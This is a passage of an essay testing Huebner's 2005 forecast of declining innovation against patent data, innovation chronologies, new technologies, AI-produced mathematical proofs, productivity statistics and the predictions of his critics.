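The rate has fallen since 2019. *Science and Engineering Indicators*, from the federal statistics agency NCSES, counts patents by owner instead of inventor. It reports that US owners received 179,000 patents in 2019 and 152,000 in 2024, the latter about 447 per million people. IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* reports 136,131 grants to US companies in 2025, down more than 5% from the previous year. That is about 398 per million, barely above the 1916 peak, but it leaves out patents not owned by companies. StatNano's *Total patents in USPTO*, a broader count, lists 164,569 American patents in 2025,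 or about 480 per million.

The long rise and recent fall in patent grants are both poor guides to innovation. IBM received more than 8,600 US patents in 2021 and just under 2,200 in 2025. According to IFI CLAIMS, the company had chosen to stop pursuing the highest total and to concentrate on a few fields, such as cloud computing and AI. Other companies keep fast-moving technology secret instead of patenting it. The US patent office is also slow. It had more than 1.2 million applications in its system in 2025 and took 26.5 months on average to reach a decision. A fall in grants can therefore reflect company strategy or a backlog of applications. And, as NCSES points out, an individual patent may go unused.

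The same doubts apply to the rise before 2019, which could partly reflect companies patenting more of what they invent. But the extra patents do seem to have some value. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending rose, while the link between a firm's patenting and its growth in labour productivity stayed positive and fairly steady.

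### Were there 24 important innovations in 2024?

Huebner's main forecast, a rate below three events per billion people in 2024, amounts to about 24 events in the year.

An exact check would require extending the event list past 2003 by the standard Bunch and Hellemans applied, which existed only in their judgment. A new compiler could approximate that standard by recounting a period they covered, such as 1980 to 2003, and adjusting the new rules until the totals matched. Otherwise, a count of 60 events for 2024 might only mean that the new compiler used a looser standard.

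An easier test doesn't require a list that uses Huebner's standard for including events. His curve gives about 38 events a year in the mid-1990s and 23 in 2024, a fall of 40%. If he was right, any list that treats both periods alike should show a fall of about that size, however many entries it has. The Wikipedia method of Buera and colleagues would suit this test well, because a language model could apply identical instructions to every year. But their count stops at 1999 to give Wikipedia's editors time to catch up, so a fair result for 2024 may be decades away.

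*Inventive processes in nature* plots innovations per billion people per year, Huebner's own measure, using two different sources. The first seven points come from a timeline of historic inventions. The last two come from patents, on the assumption that 2% of applications see any real use. If the true share were 4%, those two points would double, so combining the sources leaves the recent trend dependent on a guess.

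The chronologies that do cover recent years can't settle the matter either, because their standards differ so much. The journal *Science* names one Breakthrough of the Year, so by that standard every year has exactly one. Day-by-day lists of science news are much less selective. Their entries for the first three days of January 2025 include data from the Parker Solar Probe's passage through the Sun's corona, the largest dinosaur trackway found in Britain, a kit for building circuits in human cells and a new class of antibodies against malaria.

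Bunch and Hellemans were fairly generous in listing spaceflight events, as their many shuttle entries show. In 2024, a private company landed a spacecraft on the Moon for the first time, China brought back the first samples from the Moon's far side, private astronauts made the first commercial spacewalk, and SpaceX caught a returning rocket booster with its launch tower. These four events are all from one field and make up a sixth of the 24 that Huebner's forecast implies for that year. An equally generous list would probably pass 24, although anyone who picks events with the answer in mind could get almost any total. Passing 24 would also be only weak evidence against the forecast, because even 30 events would be a rate of 3.7 per billion people, still well below the 5.4 on his curve in 2004.

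### New technologies outside AI

A few famous inventions can't refute the forecast, because Huebner's curve allows for more than 500 important events between 2005 and 2024. Those inventions are a better test of his belief that people had already found most of the major branches of technology.

CRISPR gene editing is the strongest candidate for a new branch. In 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed that they could program a bacterial defence system to cut DNA at a chosen place. Britain approved the first medicine based on it, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023. Genetic engineering is decades older, so Huebner could have counted CRISPR as an offshoot of an existing branch. But CRISPR made precise editing cheap enough for ordinary laboratories, and doctors can now treat diseases by editing the DNA in a patient's own cells.

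Messenger RNA vaccines also grew out of older research. Regulators first authorized them in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. These vaccines give cells instructions for making a viral protein, so developers can adapt them to a new virus by changing the instructions.

Reusable rockets and cheap solar power fit the tree image better, since both improve machines that existed long before 2005. SpaceX landed the first stage of an orbital rocket in December 2015 and reused one in March 2017. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023.

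Yet the fall in the price of solar power is a serious problem for the idea of an *economic* limit. The physics of the solar cell hardly changed in those years, so a chronology might give the whole price decline one entry or none. But if electricity costs a tenth as much, projects that were too expensive in 2010 can become worth developing, and Huebner's count can't measure that change.

### Results from AI

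AI has produced results on a different scale, but most are too recent to affect the 2024 test. Huebner accepted in 2005 that an innovation counts whether a person or a machine makes it, so these results belong in his measure.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If one in fifteen of the 372 results belonged in a chronology, this release would provide about a year's worth of events at Huebner's threshold.

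Two results from the following month would surely qualify. One was a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The other was a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. It establishes that no method can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof and OpenAI followed with another, both in versions that a computer can check.

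These are scientific results, but Huebner's limit concerns technology that is worth its cost. The event list includes both, so a proof would raise his rate of innovation without leading to a new product. VP ≠ VNP even rules out a class of fast algorithms. Mathematical results can take a long time to become useful, and some never do.

The cost of AI bears more directly on an economic limit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Lower prices make more uses worth paying for, as with solar power, although answering test questions is not yet a useful product.

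IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier. The increase shows that companies expect AI to lead to products, though patent counts are an imperfect measure of innovation.

### Productivity and research

US output per hour is growing at about its usual rate, but it should be growing unusually fast if AI had already made the economy much better at producing useful technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range over the past two years.

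Growth in output per hour of 2.1% a year fits Huebner's forecast better than it fits the views of his most optimistic critics, but not especially well. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years. If an economy were running out of worthwhile technology, growth should fall well below its old average, unless investment or better education made up the difference. The figure is also little evidence about the mathematics of late 2026, which came after the quarter ended.

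NCSES cite an estimate by Jones and Summers (2020) that a dollar of research and development yields $5 to $10 in benefits, probably after a delay of three to six years. A return that high is hard to reconcile with Huebner's estimate that 85% of worthwhile technology had already been developed. But it is an average return, and an economic limit depends on whether the next project is worth funding.

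Some American figures suggest a slowdown in turning research into products. According to NCSES, the number of new technology licences issued by US universities fell from a peak of 8,688 in 2021 to 7,813 in 2024. The number of companies founded to develop university technology fell from 1,119 in 2020 to 962 in 2024. Scientific papers with an author in American business fell from more than 58,000 in 2008 to just over 51,000 in 2023. These declines are modest, and two of the three start from a peak around the pandemic, so they are weak evidence for a limit. Companies may also be publishing less to keep their work from competitors, which is why some patent less.

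AI could change this outlook if it reversed the long fall in research productivity. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI’s Early Impact on Science Productivity*, treats that fall as a possible partial explanation for slower US productivity growth over the past half century. So far, the evidence on AI concerns papers more than products. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and that research using AI covered a somewhat narrower range of topics.

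AI probably does not account for all of the threefold difference, since ambitious scientists with large teams may have adopted it sooner. The number of papers is also a poor measure of discovery, and if AI mainly helps researchers write up more results in crowded fields, Huebner's rate of innovation would hardly change. The study includes work done before the strongest current models, which can produce results their users could not have found alone.

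### The critics' own forecasts

Among Huebner's critics, Drexler made the boldest prediction. He told Adler that nanotechnology alone would overcome the barriers Huebner foresaw. He expected engineers to surpass what living cells do and build desktop machines that manufacture products atom by atom. More than twenty years later, nobody has such a machine. Researchers can push single atoms around a surface and fold DNA into designed shapes, but neither technique comes close to general-purpose manufacturing.

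Drexler said the technology he predicted would take many years of research and gave no date, so his prediction hasn't strictly failed. But he used it as a reason to reject Huebner's forecast for 2024, and by then the technology had contributed nothing. Of the capabilities he proposed tracking, computation and data transmission have become far cheaper, while airliners fly no faster than they did in 2005.

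Smart's predictions have held up better. Patents per person passed their old peak in 2013, as his newer figures suggested they might, and machines now do some of the innovating. He had expected their work to become less visible to people, but the AI proofs of 2026 made headlines, so anyone compiling a history of innovation would be unlikely to miss them. His larger prediction is a "singularity", after which change is too fast to foresee, sometime between 2040 and 2080.

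Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains isn't due until 2050 either. Even if $1,000 already bought the computing power of one brain, computing per dollar would have to double 33 times to match nearly ten billion of them. That is a doubling about every nine months for the next 24 years, twice as fast as the 18 months in Adler's version of Moore's law. Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall is faster still, but it includes savings from better software, whereas Kurzweil's forecast concerns the price of raw computing.
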